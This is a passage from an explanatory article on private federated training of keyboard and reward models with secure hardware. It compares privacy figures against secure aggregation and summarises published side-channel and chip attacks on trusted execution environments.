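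The program can also space each device's contributions as far apart as possible. The table compares the two systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds of 6,500 devices each.

| | Phones compute updates | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Most contributions from one device | 8 | 3 |
| Shortest gap | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

An English model from the new system had ρ = 0.215, a third of the 0.641 for the model then in use. By Google's published conversions for similar models, ε fell from about 7.5 to about 4. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, users typed just as fast with the new model and corrected about as many words. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

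So far the largest model trained this way has 10 million parameters, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues expect much larger ones to need GPUs. Ten million parameters would be enough for a reward model that trains only an adapter or a last layer, provided that the frozen language model underneath can also run in secure hardware. Google has run a language model with 4 billion parameters in secure hardware to sort transcripts from a voice recorder app by topic (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*).

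For a rater pool, the larger benefit may be that the program can read individual labels. It could check raters against test questions, measure the distances needed to remove outliers, or group raters by taste. A server that receives only an encrypted sum can't do any of these. Raters could also upload their labels once and go offline. If the program revealed anything about individuals, such as a list of careless raters, the developer would still have to count that as a release outside the privacy guarantee.

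### Trusting a chip or trusting a protocol

Secure hardware also solves the problem of fake phones. The program adds the full noise itself, so a server that knows every other contribution still learns little about the last one. But users must then trust the chip. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker does not collude with the operator. They also acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent leaks through **side channels**, the traces a running program leaves in timing and memory use.

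Researchers from Google and the German security institute CISPA demonstrated these leaks in *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025). Without decrypting anything, they recorded which parts of memory a program touched on AMD's secure servers, in units of 4 kilobytes and, for some traces, 64 bytes. They used such traces to attack a program that Google uses to find common entries, such as places or websites, across many phones. The program added noise to its output, but its memory use depended on the users' data. Intel, AMD and Arm all treat these two kinds of leak as the software developer's responsibility. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of Intel's version, describes the same gap.

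Neither study attacked the keyboard's training program, but a word predictor is a natural target. In the 2023 design, each word has a row of 96 numbers, which would take 384 bytes at standard precision. A 4-kilobyte unit of memory would then hold about ten words, so an operator who saw which units the program read could narrow each typed word down to about ten candidates. Preference labels should be easier to protect because each label affects only one number, the error that scales the gradient. A careful programmer can therefore make the computer perform the same steps whichever label the rater chose. The prompts and answers would still be exposed in the same way as typed words.

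A malicious program can leak much more. *SNPeek* describes one that sent data to the server's operator at 497 kilobits per second, enough for nearly half a million preference labels a second. Publishing the code makes such a leak hard to hide. But the 2026 system lets a developer keep the code that prepares each user's data secret, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that side channels limit the protection in that case.

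Other attacks target the chip itself. The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the memory traffic of Intel and AMD servers. In some cases they extracted the chips' secret attestation keys, even from fully updated machines. With such a key, an operator could make an ordinary computer pass for a secure one. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because its design does not cover physical attacks. Physical access may not be necessary, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root key seed from one generation of AMD servers.

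Excluding physical attacks matters because the operator, the party users want protection from, usually owns the servers. A hardware failure lets the operator read what people typed, whereas a failure of secure aggregation exposes individual updates, which reveal a lot but not the full text. When the server adds the noise, as in 2023, secure aggregation shows the operator exact sums even when everything works. A rater who fears a curious employer more than a determined attacker is probably better off with the hardware, especially if a separate company runs it.

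Google no longer considers secure hardware alone sufficient for some purposes. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding side channels, so they run a new form of secure aggregation inside the hardware. Each phone sends one encrypted message and doesn't need to stay online. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the noisy total, and the server never decrypts an individual contribution, even inside the hardware. Google is applying this to statistics about Android's safety features, not to training.

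The combination would also suit a small reward model. Raters' devices would compute and clip the gradients, as phones did in 2023, and a published program would process only their encrypted sum. The hardware running the program would never hold individual labels, so side channels could reveal little about them. But the program would again be unable to check a rater's work, and each device would have to send a new message for every round it joined.
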